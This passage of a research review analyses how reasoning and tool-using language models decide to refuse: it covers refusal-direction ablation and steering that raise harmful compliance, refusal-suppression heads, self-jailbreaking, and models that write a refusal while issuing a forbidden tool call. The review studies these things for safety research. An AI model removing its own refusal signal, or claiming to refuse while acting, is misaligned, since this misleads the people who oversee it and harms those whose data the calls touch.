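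A probe that saw only the first word predicted refusal little or no better than guessing. *First Token Matters* (2026) helps explain this result. It found that a reasoning model's last few layers strongly favour an affirmative opening word and suppress words such as "Sorry", whether or not the model goes on to refuse. This bias also rules out the shortcut that Arditi and colleagues used to choose a refusal direction, which estimated the chance of refusal from the first word of the reply.

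The two sets of results are compatible because they compare different things. Ri and colleagues took one completion per prompt for their probe, so it mostly had to distinguish between prompts. Suppose 90 out of 100 prompts each lead to the same outcome every time, and the other ten each lead to refusal half the time. A probe that reads only the prompt could be right about 95 times out of 100, even if the chain of thought fully determined the outcome for those ten.

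The same reasoning applies to their finding that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the chain. Ri and colleagues wrote eight chains per prompt, cut each at several points, and sampled eight answers from every cut. Their measure of disagreement was

4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of refusals, so an even split gives 1 and a unanimous result gives 0. The average was below 0.2 in every model once a fifth of the chain was in place. But prompts with a foregone outcome score close to 0 at any cut, and they pull the average down. GPT-OSS-20B could still drift gradually on the minority of prompts where its answers vary, which are the prompts that resampling can tell us about.

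Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt with reasoning and 32 without, which gives a rough upper bound on how much the chain of thought contributes to the decision to refuse. The majority outcome stayed the same on 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where reasoning changed the outcome, no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Qwen3-8B complied more often, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more often.

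Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar when models choose whether to use a tool. A linear probe could predict the choice, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When they steered the model into the opposite choice, its chain of thought often justified the new choice.

So the prompt probably determines most outcomes, and the chain of thought sways the borderline ones. A refusal direction taken from the end of the prompt should therefore still considerably affect whether a reasoning model refuses.

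### Ablation in the four models

Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two directions per model. For the end-of-prompt direction, they compared prompts the model refused in at least 80% of its answers with prompts it complied with in at least 80%. For the chain direction, they compared individual reasoning chains that led to refusal in all five answers with chains that led to compliance in all five, averaging over every reasoning token. The two directions therefore come from different examples as well as different tokens, and either difference could explain a gap between their effects.

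To choose a layer, the researchers ablated the candidate direction from each layer on a small part of the held-out prompts and compared the full outputs for harmfulness and coherence. The best layer for the chain direction was four to eight layers deeper than the best layer for the end-of-prompt direction. The final measurements used the same held-out set, so they may somewhat overstate how well the chosen layers work.

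The table's first two columns of results show the average score after ablation on 24 prompts that all four models had consistently refused. The other three show the share of all 487 held-out prompts that each model refused, where an average score below 0.4 counts as a refusal.

| Model | Score, chain direction removed | Score, end-of-prompt direction removed | Refused, unmodified | Refused, chain direction removed | Refused, end-of-prompt direction removed |
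|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 0.89 | 0.29 | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.71 | 0.82 | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.52 | 0.56 | 93.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% |

Harmful compliance rose in every model, whichever direction the researchers removed. Measured refusals nearly disappeared on the full set, falling from 93.4% to 3.5% in GPT-OSS-20B, but the threshold exaggerates the effect. If half the answers to a prompt refuse and half fully comply, the prompt averages 0.5 and no longer counts as refused.

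Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B scored only 0.50 to 0.60 on the 24 consistently refused prompts, which are the harder test. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.44 to 0.49, close to the maximum, so most answers were either refusals or full compliance, and ablation often failed altogether. The Qwen chat models used as a baseline gave harmful answers 75–84% of the time. The prompts and scoring were different, so the comparison is loose, but it supports the researchers' judgement that ablation is less reliable in reasoning models.

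The chain direction was clearly more effective only in the distilled Llama. In the other three models, the end-of-prompt direction had the higher average on the 24 prompts, but the chain direction left slightly fewer refusals on the full set. These differences are too small, and 24 prompts are too few, to rank the two directions.

After the researchers removed GPT-OSS-20B's end-of-prompt direction, about 40% of its chains on the 24 prompts never finished, compared with 2.4% before, and some looped or turned to gibberish. Unfinished runs were scored as 0, so the finished ones must have averaged about 0.94. Removing the direction therefore eliminated refusal almost completely in the runs that finished.

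### The cost to reasoning ability

Ablation also made the models worse at ordinary problems. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave each model three tests before and after removing the chain direction: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BBEH Mini (difficult reasoning puzzles). Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5–30% of the original score. Single scores on tests this small are noisy, but noise alone would rarely move ten of twelve in the same direction.

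Arditi and colleagues found that ablation barely lowered chat models' average scores. But most of their tests needed only short answers, and the largest drop was a relative 13% in Qwen 7B's score on school maths problems. Ablation may have harmed multi-step work most even then. In a reasoning model, it alters the activations at every token of a chain that can run to thousands of tokens, and one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong.

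The researchers suggest instead that the direction is partly entangled with general ability. That is plausible for a vector averaged over whole chains. Reasoning that leads to a refusal involves weighing considerations and checking against rules, and a difference in means may capture some of that processing along with refusal. Ablating a random direction of the same kind would help separate the two explanations by showing how much damage any interference with a long chain causes.

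### How the claim changed between 2025 and 2026

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) made a stronger claim on narrower evidence in the first version of this work, a workshop paper titled *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*. They studied only the distilled Llama and concluded that it decides whether to refuse inside the chain of thought, not at the end of the prompt. They computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between refusing and complying runs over the first 150 tokens of reasoning. They called it a "caution" direction because activations lay furthest along it where the text discussed legal and ethical problems.

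Removing the refusal direction raised the average StrongREJECT score on 116 requests from 0.01 to 0.71, and removing a direction computed from a slightly larger set of examples raised it to 0.78. The starting figure of 0.01 is too low because the researchers had selected requests that the model refused in a single run. When they sampled five responses to each request from the unmodified model, the average was 0.14, which still leaves a large effect.

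The earlier version's main evidence that the models decide in the chain was that ablating an end-of-prompt direction barely worked, with a score of 0.06. But that direction came from layer 17, chosen because the chain activations separated best there. The later version searched for the best layer for each direction, and on its own test prompts the end-of-prompt direction reached 0.29 in the same model. It was still far behind the chain direction in the distilled Llama but not in the other three models, so the original result was largely specific to one model.

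In 2025, a probe had also predicted refusal more accurately from the chain of thought than from the end of the prompt. But the researchers had only 81 examples and held out a quarter of them, so they based the comparison on about 20. Ri and colleagues used thousands of prompts and found a strong signal at the end of the prompt in four other models. The distilled Llama may be a real exception, since whether it refuses a given request often depends on how its chain of thought happens to begin.

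The two versions also differ on when the decision happens within the chain. In 2025 the researchers described caution as building up through the reasoning, and showed a chain that turned cautious partway and ended in a refusal. The later resampling showed that the first sentence often settles the outcome in the same model. Ri and colleagues labelled the sentences in thousands of chains as leaning towards refusal or compliance, then sampled 100 answers before and after each swing between the two. Depending on the model, 71–92% of swings had no significant effect on the answer. The rest nearly always pushed it in the direction the text suggested.

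One result from 2025 has held up better. Ablating the caution direction only while the model wrote its chain of thought, and not its final answer, still gave a score of 0.69, compared with 0.78 for ablation throughout. Most of the effect therefore comes through the chain, either through its words or through the altered activations that later tokens attend to. Yang and colleagues tried to separate these two routes by steering with the chain held fixed and with it regenerated.

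By 2026 the researchers had stopped using the name "caution" and wrote that a single direction captured refusal less cleanly in reasoning models than in chat models.

### Which of the four claims survive

Reading refusal from activations holds up best in reasoning models. Activations predict refusal well both at the end of the prompt and in the chain of thought. But the evidence comes from trained probes, which can combine many small cues that the refusal direction alone would not capture.

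Removing a refusal direction still works in reasoning models, but less well. Removing one direction made the two R1 distillations comply with most of the requests they had refused, though the distilled Llama required the chain direction. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B complied with only a little over half at best, even after a search across layers. Removing several directions might work better, as it did in some chat models, and the low similarity between the chain and end-of-prompt directions is a reason to try it.

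The evidence that adding the caution vector induces refusal comes from the distilled Llama in 2025. Adding the vector at 1.5 times its natural size lowered the average score from 0.93 to 0.24 on harmful requests that the model had previously answered. Those requests came from the same set used to derive the vector, so the result doesn't show whether the effect holds on new requests. The original claim was also about harmless requests, where inducing refusal is much harder than it is when the model is already close to refusing.

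The intervention does not spare the models' reasoning ability. Scores on reasoning tests fall by 5–30% in relative terms, far more than in chat models, and the damage is worse in GPT-OSS-20B, which leaves chains of thought unfinished. This damage does not explain the rise in compliance, because StrongREJECT gives points only for specific and convincing answers, and a broken output scores zero.

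## How activations and written reasoning share control of refusal

Steering can change a reasoning model's answer directly, through the activations, or indirectly, by changing the chain of thought the model writes. Yang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in the R1-distilled Llama 8B by varying the steering and the written reasoning independently.

### Changing the steering and the text separately

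They computed difference-in-means directions from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones. One direction came from the last token of the prompt, and another from the last token of the marker that closes the chain of thought. To steer away from refusal, they subtracted a multiple of the direction at every token in one layer. They tested on 100 other harmful requests from JailbreakBench and report that the unmodified model refused all of them. The model always wrote its most probable next token, so the same input gave the same output.

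The table shows how often the model complied, using the end-of-prompt direction.

| Chain of thought | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 39% |
| None | no figure | 70% |
| Regenerated under steering | 48% | 94% |

In the first row, the model keeps the chain it wrote without steering and writes only a new answer. The chain's wording is the same in both columns, so the 39% comes from the activations. The direction from the end of the chain gave a similar result, at 43%. The steering also covered the tokens of the old chain, so some of its effect may come from changing how the model processed that text.

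The third row uses chains that the model wrote under steering. In the left column, the model reads these chains with steering off, so the 48% compliance comes from their wording. When the model read them with steering on, compliance reached 94%.

The two effects are nearly additive, since 39 and 48 make 87. If every request that flipped under one change also flipped under both, then at least seven requests needed both. This fits the idea that a model refuses when a sum of contributions passes a threshold, and that steering and rewritten reasoning each lower the sum. But seven requests are too few to rely on. The classifier that judged the answers, a version of Llama Guard, agreed with human labels on only 86% of 50 responses. (Searching for stock refusal phrases, as Arditi and colleagues had done, caught just 36% of the refusals in that sample.) The steered figures are also somewhat inflated,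 because they come from the layers that worked best on the test requests themselves.

In an earlier experiment on the same model, Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated their caution direction only while the model wrote its chain, and most of the effect remained. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the new chain alone kept only about half of the effect. This may be because Yamaguchi and colleagues' model could still draw on the altered activations at the chain's tokens when it answered, whereas Yang and colleagues had the unmodified model read the new text afresh. The interventions and scoring also differ, so this is only a possible explanation.

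The words of the chain also affect refusal in other models. Ri and colleagues tested SafePath, a defence that places a short safety reminder at the start of the chain without editing the activations. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 30.7% in Olmo-3-7B-Think and from 86.9% to 68.2% in Qwen3-8B. Refusal of harmless requests also rose, from 21.2% to 49.1% and from 6.0% to 13.5% respectively. Adding text therefore worked much like adding a refusal direction, which also increases refusal of harmless requests. In GPT-OSS-20B both rates moved by only about four percentage points, which fits the gradual shifts that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in that model.

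Written reasoning can also move a model towards compliance without outside intervention. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after ordinary training on mathematics or code, reasoning models sometimes reasoned their way into answering harmful requests, for instance by assuming that the user had a harmless purpose. Yang and colleagues noticed a related pattern in the reasoning chains they inspected, where the steered chains left out the ethical objections that the unsteered chains dwelt on. They did not check whether this held across all their samples, or whether deleting the ethical sentences alone would change the answer.

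### The missing control

Under steering, the model complied 39% of the time with the original chain and 70% of the time with no chain. Yang and colleagues conclude that the original chain counteracts the steering by rebuilding the refusal signal. To support this, they would need the compliance rate with no chain and no steering, which their results table doesn't include.

If the missing figure is 0%, steering adds 70 points without a chain and only 39 with one, so the chain weakens the effect of steering. If it is 31%, steering adds 39 points in both cases, so the chain still favours refusal but does not weaken steering. Steering adds 39 and 46 points in the other two rows of the table, and a similar gain in the middle row would put the missing figure between 24% and 31%.

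The closest substitute is in *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested DeepSeek's R1 models with an empty thinking block and no steering. The models answered more safely than with their usual reasoning, which suggests that removing the chain would not by itself have produced much of the 70%. This favours Yang and colleagues' interpretation but doesn't settle the matter, because Jiang and colleagues measured an average over requests, many of which the models normally answered. That average could improve even if the models started answering some requests they used to refuse.

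The 0% baseline is also a problem. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found a 32% rate of harmful answers from the same model on JailbreakBench. Jiang and colleagues judged only 46.6% of its responses to the 310 requests in the StrongREJECT set safe, even when it always chose the most probable token. JailbreakBench contains only 100 harmful requests, so Yang and colleagues could not have reached 0% by discarding the ones the model answered. Differences in prompt format or judge may explain the gap. If the true baseline in Yang and colleagues' setup were 32%, steering with the chain fixed would have added only seven percentage points.

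Some flips might also have happened under any disturbance, since small changes in the first sentence of the chain can reverse this model's outcome. Steering with a random vector and letting the model write a new chain would show how many of the 94 requests flip for this reason.

Based on their results, Yang and colleagues propose detecting the refusal signal in the activations and suppressing the chain of thought, so that the written reasoning cannot override the signal. This defence might help against attacks made through text, but it would work poorly against someone who can alter the activations, because the steered model complied more often without a chain of thought than with its original one.

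### A drop in the refusal score at the end of reasoning

Yin and colleagues view reasoning less favourably. They argue that many poorly aligned reasoning models identify a harmful request and maintain a tendency to refuse it during their reasoning, but lose that tendency just before they answer.

Their evidence comes from a logistic-regression probe on the last layer, whose output they call the refusal score. They trained it at the final token of the marker that closes the chain of thought, using harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset that the model had refused and ordinary conversations that it had answered. The probe reached more than 95% accuracy on held-out examples. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the chain, and rescaled token positions to a 0–100 range because chains differ in length.

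In poorly aligned models, including the R1 distillations of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, the score rose to a plateau and then fell sharply over the last few tokens. Yin and colleagues call this fall the refusal cliff. It was steeper in deeper layers. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking, which gave fewer harmful answers, showed little or no fall, and their scores sometimes rose at the end. During the plateau, the poorly aligned models scored about as high as safer models of the same family.

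The fall occurs at the marker that closes the chain. This marker is nearly identical in every response and its tokens carry no content of their own, so any change there must depend on information from earlier tokens. Attention brings in that information through many units, called heads, in each layer.

To find the heads responsible, Yin and colleagues took the output of one head at a time at the point of the fall, set the other heads in the layer to zero, and ran the result through the probe:

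s = W·Δh + b

Here Δh is what the head adds to the residual stream, and W and b are the probe's fitted weights and constant. The calculation leaves out the step that converts the result into a probability, so each head's contribution stays on a linear scale. If W were (1, −2), a head that adds (0.5, 0.1) would contribute 0.3 before b is added, a small push towards refusal. A head that adds (0.2, 0.6) would contribute −1.0, a larger push away from it. The calculation covers only what a head writes directly into the final sum, so it misses a head that lowers the score by influencing later layers.

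Most heads contributed little, but a small number, mainly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. The researchers call these refusal suppression heads. To test how the heads affect behaviour, the researchers set the output of the most suppressive ones to zero and rescaled the activations to keep their overall size stable. Removing the top 10% more than doubled the refusal score. Removing the top 3%, or about 31 of the 1,024 heads in a model the size of Llama 8B, cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. The unmodified distillations of Llama and Qwen had rates of 32.0% and 31.2% on JailbreakBench.

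This is stronger evidence than the probe alone because it shows a change in the model's behavior. Some of that change may not be refusal, though, because Yin and colleagues count every answer that is not harmful as a refusal. They warn that removing many heads can make the output collapse, and collapsed output would also be counted as refusal. Removing 3% of heads at random would show how much of the effect depends on these particular heads, and testing harmless requests would show whether the model now refuses everything. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer some independent support for looking at heads in *When Thinking Backfires*. They studied models that became less aligned as their reasoning was strengthened, and also linked the problem to certain attention heads.

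### Choosing examples for safety training

Yin and colleagues also used the fall to choose training data. For each example, they subtracted the final refusal score from its highest value during reasoning, then fine-tuned the models on the examples with the largest gaps. The share of the data used is given as 1.7% in the abstract and 1.3% in the introduction. The 1.7% figure is right, because the experiment used 700 of about 40,000 examples (1.75%) and the results table lists a reduction of 98.3%.

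Harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell to 5.0% in the distilled Llama and 3.0% in the distilled Qwen, and to 2.5% and 1.0% after training on the full set. On adversarial requests from WildJailbreak, they fell from 19.0% to 6.0% in the Llama model and from 38.0% to 6.0% in the Qwen model. Scores on two general tests changed by about a point or less.

The results table has no row for 700 examples picked at random, so it doesn't show whether choosing them by the size of the fall helped. Perhaps any few hundred safety examples would do nearly as well. The table also leaves out refusals of harmless requests, which training on a small safety set can increase. When Ri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 examples, compliance with harmful requests fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but refusal of harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 45.5%.

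### Whether the probe reads refusal or harmfulness

In the probe's training data, every refused request was harmful and every answered request was harmless. A probe that detected only harmful subject matter would have separated the two groups just as well. Zhao and colleagues showed that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in chat models. *HARC* (2026) compared the two directions across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the model from which DeepSeek made its Llama distillation. They were closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. Yin and colleagues placed their probe in the last layer, where confusing harmfulness with refusal would matter most.

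What the probe detects probably depends on the token. The researchers trained it at the end of the chain, where the model is about to write the first word of its reply. The last layer has to determine that word, so the probe can detect the beginning of an apology. Scores at this point also differ between safe and unsafe models on the same kind of harmful request, which would not happen if the probe detected only harmfulness. In the middle of the chain, the next word is part of the reasoning, so a high score there must reflect something else, most likely the harmful subject matter.

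If so, the probe may be responding to the topic for most of the chain and to the coming reply at the end, and the fall in its score need not mean that the model was heading toward refusal and then switched. The effect of removing heads also fits this explanation. Heads that steer the first word away from an apology would lower the score at that token, and removing them would produce more refusals, whether or not the model had been heading toward refusal earlier.

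Ri and colleagues also worked with the last layer, but they asked a different question: how well activations at each point distinguish chains that end in refusal from chains that end in compliance. They used a version of the Fisher ratio,

J = ‖mean(refused) − mean(complied)‖² / scatter within the groups

which is large when the two averages lie far apart relative to the spread around them. In all four of their models, J was high at the first token of the chain, low through the middle and high again at the end. The middle of the chain, where Yin and colleagues found their steady plateau, was the part that said least about the outcome. Some of this dip may be an artefact. Chains use different words halfway through but similar ones at the beginning and end, and varied wording increases the scatter. The two studies also overlap mostly in models that show no cliff, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, so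 Ri and colleagues' results do not directly contradict those for the R1 distillations.

The R1 models' written reasoning gives another reason to doubt that these models usually keep an inclination to refuse until the last moment. If they did, one would expect many unsafe answers to follow safe reasoning. Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning and the answer separately for the whole family, from 1.5 billion parameters up to the full DeepSeek-R1. On StrongREJECT, 1.7% of responses had safe reasoning and an unsafe answer, while 34.8% were unsafe in both parts. On WildJailbreak, the figures were 6.5% and 36.5%. Most harmful answers therefore followed reasoning that was already harmful. A hidden inclination to refuse remains possible, because activations can carry information that the text does not.

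A better test would score the probe separately on harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. Ri and colleagues ran a similar test on the first token of the reasoning chain. Their probe still predicted refusal among harmful requests alone, where recognising that a request is harmful would do little to predict whether the model refuses it.

### Does reasoning strengthen refusal or weaken it?

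When Yin and colleagues cut the chain of thought short, inserted the closing marker and made the model answer at once, the score fell less and refusals increased. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found more compliance when they removed the chain. The models Yin and colleagues tested included the same distilled Llama.

The choice of requests can produce opposite results like these. Suppose a model refuses 68 of 100 harmful requests when it reasons and 80 when it doesn't, and whether it refuses a request in one condition is unrelated to whether it refuses it in the other. A researcher who tests all 100 requests finds that removing the reasoning raises refusals from 68 to 80. Another who tests only the 68 that the model refused while reasoning finds that removing it lowers refusals from 68 to about 54. Both results are correct, but when a test includes only requests that the model initially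 refused, any change in refusals must be a decrease.

Yang and colleagues' test set had this property, whereas the unmodified models in Yin and colleagues' study answered about a third of the prompts in theirs. Selection is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because both groups drew on JailbreakBench and measured very different baselines for the same model.

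The experiments also differ in that Yang and colleagues removed the chain of thought only while steering the model away from refusal, whereas Yin and colleagues cut it short without steering. Ethical objections in the chain could protect a steered model even if reasoning makes an unsteered one less safe on average. A result with neither the chain nor steering would connect the two experiments, but Yang and colleagues' table doesn't include one.

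Jiang and colleagues also found that the R1 models were safer with a very short chain of thought, or one extended far beyond its natural end, than with their usual reasoning. Neither worked as well as no reasoning at all. The researchers suggest that a longer chain gives the model a chance to reconsider unsafe ideas.

Models that let the user switch reasoning on and off give a cleaner comparison, and their results are mixed. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak. Switching reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers in all three, from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% in the 14B and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32B. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made the smallest and largest (235 billion parameters) Qwen3 models riskier, but made the mid-sized ones safer and more likely to refuse. Of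 the four models Ri and colleagues compared, only GPT-OSS-20B moved towards refusal.

These studies used different prompts and judges, so the disagreement over mid-sized Qwen3 models is hard to resolve. Still, they make a general rule unlikely, because the chain of thought can carry either refusal or compliance, depending on the model and the request.

### Three directions in GPT-OSS-120B

Most of this evidence comes from small models, many of them distilled. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) examined a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it as an open-weight reasoning model whose full chain of thought is visible to users.

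The researchers combined steering with chains of thought they supplied themselves. In a model's normal output, harmful requests and cautious reasoning tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell whether a direction represents the request, the reasoning or the refusal that follows. Supplying the chain lets researchers separate the request from the reasoning by pairing a harmful request with harmless reasoning, or the reverse.

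They identified three separable directions:

- The harmfulness direction represents how harmful the request seems before the model starts to reason. Steering along it changed behaviour smoothly, but strong steering damaged the model's general abilities.
- The refusal direction separated its two classes better than either of the others, yet steering with it was unreliable and sent the model into endless deliberation.
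- The mismatch direction represents whether the prompt and the chain of thought fit together. Steering one way along it made the model comply abruptly, and steering the other way made it doubt its own reasoning and go round in loops.

The direction that best separated refusals from answers was therefore poor at controlling refusal. Sadeghi and Becker found a milder gap between reading and steering in chat models. In GPT-OSS-120B the gap affects refusal itself, so a direction chosen for how well it separates the two could work well in a monitor and still fail as an intervention. When Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated the end-of-prompt refusal direction in the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, that model also left many chains of thought unfinished.

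This may happen because the model needs the refusal direction to finish its reasoning. These models reason over written safety rules, so their reasoning has to end in a judgement when a request is harmful. Pushing activations along the refusal direction may disturb that judgement without settling it, so the model keeps deliberating. The case study gives a broader interpretation, in which refusal results from an early harmfulness signal, the written reasoning, and a mechanism, implemented by the mismatch direction, that controls whether the reasoning overrides the signal.

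Something similar might explain why Yang and colleagues got only 48% from the rewritten chain alone. The chain conflicted with the unmodified model's own activations for the request, so the model may have given the text less weight. This is a guess, because nobody has yet looked for a mismatch direction in the distilled Llama.

Models probably also differ in how far reasoning can override their first assessment. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes Llama as committing early to refusing or complying, whereas deliberation could change GPT-OSS-20B's decision either way. Deliberation led GPT-OSS-20B to refuse in seven of seven cases and reversed a refusal in six of ten. These are too few cases to give reliable rates, but the findings agree with the resampling results for the distilled Llama and GPT-OSS-20B.

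The same study shows that harmfulness and refusal are easy to confuse in this model. At the end of the request, the refusal and harmfulness directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977, but the researchers discount that figure because they built the two directions from overlapping sets of examples. Within the chain of thought, the similarity was 0.49.

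## The refusal direction when a model calls tools

The experiments on reasoning models scored written answers. Gupta and colleagues asked whether a model that refuses a request in chat also refuses to carry it out when it has tools, and whether the refusal direction accounts for any difference. They tested Qwen3-14B, Mistral 7B, Command R 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They switched off Qwen's thinking mode, so none of the five models wrote a chain of thought.

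### One request in three settings

The study introduces 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. Each request has three versions. The first is plain chat. The second gives the model five tools for the domain, such as a function that retrieves patient records or one that changes a student's grade. The third has the same tools, but its wording applies the kind of pressure found in jailbreaks. The harmful prompts form 384 matched triples, spread evenly over three system prompts: a neutral one, one with safety reminders and one that encourages tool use.

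The study used another language model to judge whether replies were refusals, and 20 fixed rules to check the tool calls. The rules flag missing approvals, requests for protected data, and personal data sent to unapproved recipients. They flagged only 1.4–3.4% of runs with benign requests.

The rules check only tool calls, so they miss harm in the model's text. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a single tool that fetches a web page. Mistral 7B made no call on 273 harmful requests, but it answered 64.5% of them harmfully from memory.

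### From a refusal in chat to an unsafe call

Gupta and colleagues' main measure is conditioned divergence:

conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools / requests refused in chat

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289 (52%). Command R refused about 256 in chat and made an unsafe call for about 25 of them (10%) when it had tools.

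| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests | Conditioned divergence | Conditioned divergence under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The published rates imply that Llama made an unsafe call for 48% of the requests it did not refuse in chat, twice its rate for the requests it refused, so its chat refusals help predict what it will do with tools. In Qwen3-14B, chat refusals predict very little, since the rate is 62% for requests it did not refuse and 52% for those it did.

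The ranking of the models depends heavily on how often they call tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Across the five models, 73–100% of the calls on harmful requests were unsafe. A low conditioned divergence can therefore reflect infrequent tool calls rather than safe ones.

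Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered the divergence in every model, from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B. Pressure in the request made less difference than the presence of tools. Llama's figures should be read with some caution, because its rate of unsafe calls before any intervention is 29% in the main experiment but 45%, 52% and 61% in the baselines for the later experiments. Those baselines use fewer prompts, but the other models' rates differ by less than ten percentage points between experiments.

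### Refusing in words while making the call

A model can also refuse in its text and still make the tool call in the same run. In one of Gupta and colleagues' transcripts, Gemma wrote that it had only simulated a search for a privileged legal file and would not execute it, but its output contained a working tool call for the search.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, built a benchmark around this pattern. They tested six frontier models from early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, in six regulated domains. The models could call tools for up to ten turns. For each run, the researchers checked both whether the model had made a forbidden call and whether its final message was a refusal. The benchmark has no chat-only version, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as posing each request once in chat and once with tools.

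With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, but it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). This share was 7% for Claude and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. With safety reminders, it ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

These numbers are harder to interpret because the final message comes after the calls, so a model may fetch restricted data, recognise the problem and then decline to pass the data on. Cartagena and Teixeira still count this as a violation because in a real system the query would already have gone through. Conditioned divergence avoids this ambiguity by taking the refusal from a separate chat run, but the chat and tool prompts then differ in wording.

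A model's willingness to use tools also affects its score on this benchmark. Under the neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models did so in 21–33%. But Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time.

These models had a budget for reasoning before they acted, so the benchmark gives some behavioural evidence about reasoning agents. Cartagena and Teixeira sorted the unsafe runs with a keyword classifier, which labelled 222 of Claude's 254 as cases where the chain of thought acknowledged the risk before the model went ahead. Nobody checked the classifier against human labels, so the proportion is rough, but the model clearly did sometimes make the call after acknowledging the risk in writing.

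Smaller open models can also refuse in writing while making the tool call. When Nawal and colleagues' seven models fetched the page for a harmful request, they wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time. The rate ranged from zero in Mistral 7B to 47% in Mistral Nemo 12B. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports violations rising from 0% in text-only chat to as much as 85% with tools available.

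### What happens to the refusal signal

To look for a cause, Gupta and colleagues took each model's refusal direction from the chat prompts and measured how far the last token of each prompt lay along that direction, with and without tools. Across 96 matched harmful requests, the average was lower with tools in every model except Llama.

The fall was small compared with the gap between harmful and benign chat prompts. It was 1.4 out of 7 in Mistral and about 2,900 out of 18,500 in Gemma, so harmful requests with tools moved only 16–20% of the way towards the benign average.

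It is also unclear whether the fall has anything to do with refusal in particular. Adding tools changes much of the prompt, so activations may shift in many directions at once. Rodríguez and colleagues checked this in eight open models, including the same Llama 3.1 70B, with the formula

d = |average shift along a direction| / spread of the activations along it

They computed d for the direction separating harmful from benign requests and for 400 random directions. In Qwen3-8B, the harm direction had a d of 0.74, while the median random direction had 1.11. The harm direction did not rank above the 60th percentile in any of the eight models. Gupta and colleagues did not run this comparison for their own result, so the fall they measured might be part of a general shift. Such a shift could still weaken refusal if later layers use the harm direction, but it would not show that tools specifically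 suppress the model's response to harm.

Gupta and colleagues also recomputed the direction from the prompts with tools. Its cosine similarity with the chat direction was 0.74 in Qwen3-14B, 0.77 in Mistral and 0.80 in Gemma, but 0.39 in Command R and 0.21 in Llama. Rodríguez and colleagues obtained 0.26 for the same Llama model with different prompts, which makes Llama's low value more credible. Directions they computed from separate halves of the data in one setting had a similarity of at least 0.94, so sampling noise cannot explain values this low.

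The chat direction, used without modification, still predicted unsafe calls in all five models. AUROC was lowest in Mistral (0.76) and highest in Llama (0.86), the model whose direction had changed most and whose average score had not fallen.

This AUROC may partly reflect whether the model was about to call any tool, safe or unsafe. Most calls on harmful requests were unsafe, so a score that predicted only whether the model would call a tool would also predict many of the unsafe calls. The researchers picked the layer where the harmful and benign averages were furthest apart. This put all five directions 81–84% of the way through the network, just past the 80% limit that Arditi and colleagues set to avoid directions that only represent the next word. At the end of a prompt with tools, the next word begins either a call or a sentence, and a late direction could pick up on that difference.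 Only Command R's direction passed Arditi and colleagues' KL check. Qwen3-14B and Llama had other layers that would have passed, but Mistral and Gemma had none in the range searched.

### Putting the signal back

If tools cause unsafe calls by weakening the refusal signal, restoring the signal should prevent them. Gupta and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which copies part of the activations from one run into another. They ran each harmful request with tools and replaced only its component along the refusal direction with the value from the matched chat prompt:

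x′ = x + (r̂·x_chat − r̂·x)r̂

If a request scores 5 in chat and 3 with tools, the patch adds 2 along the refusal direction and does not change the rest of the activation.

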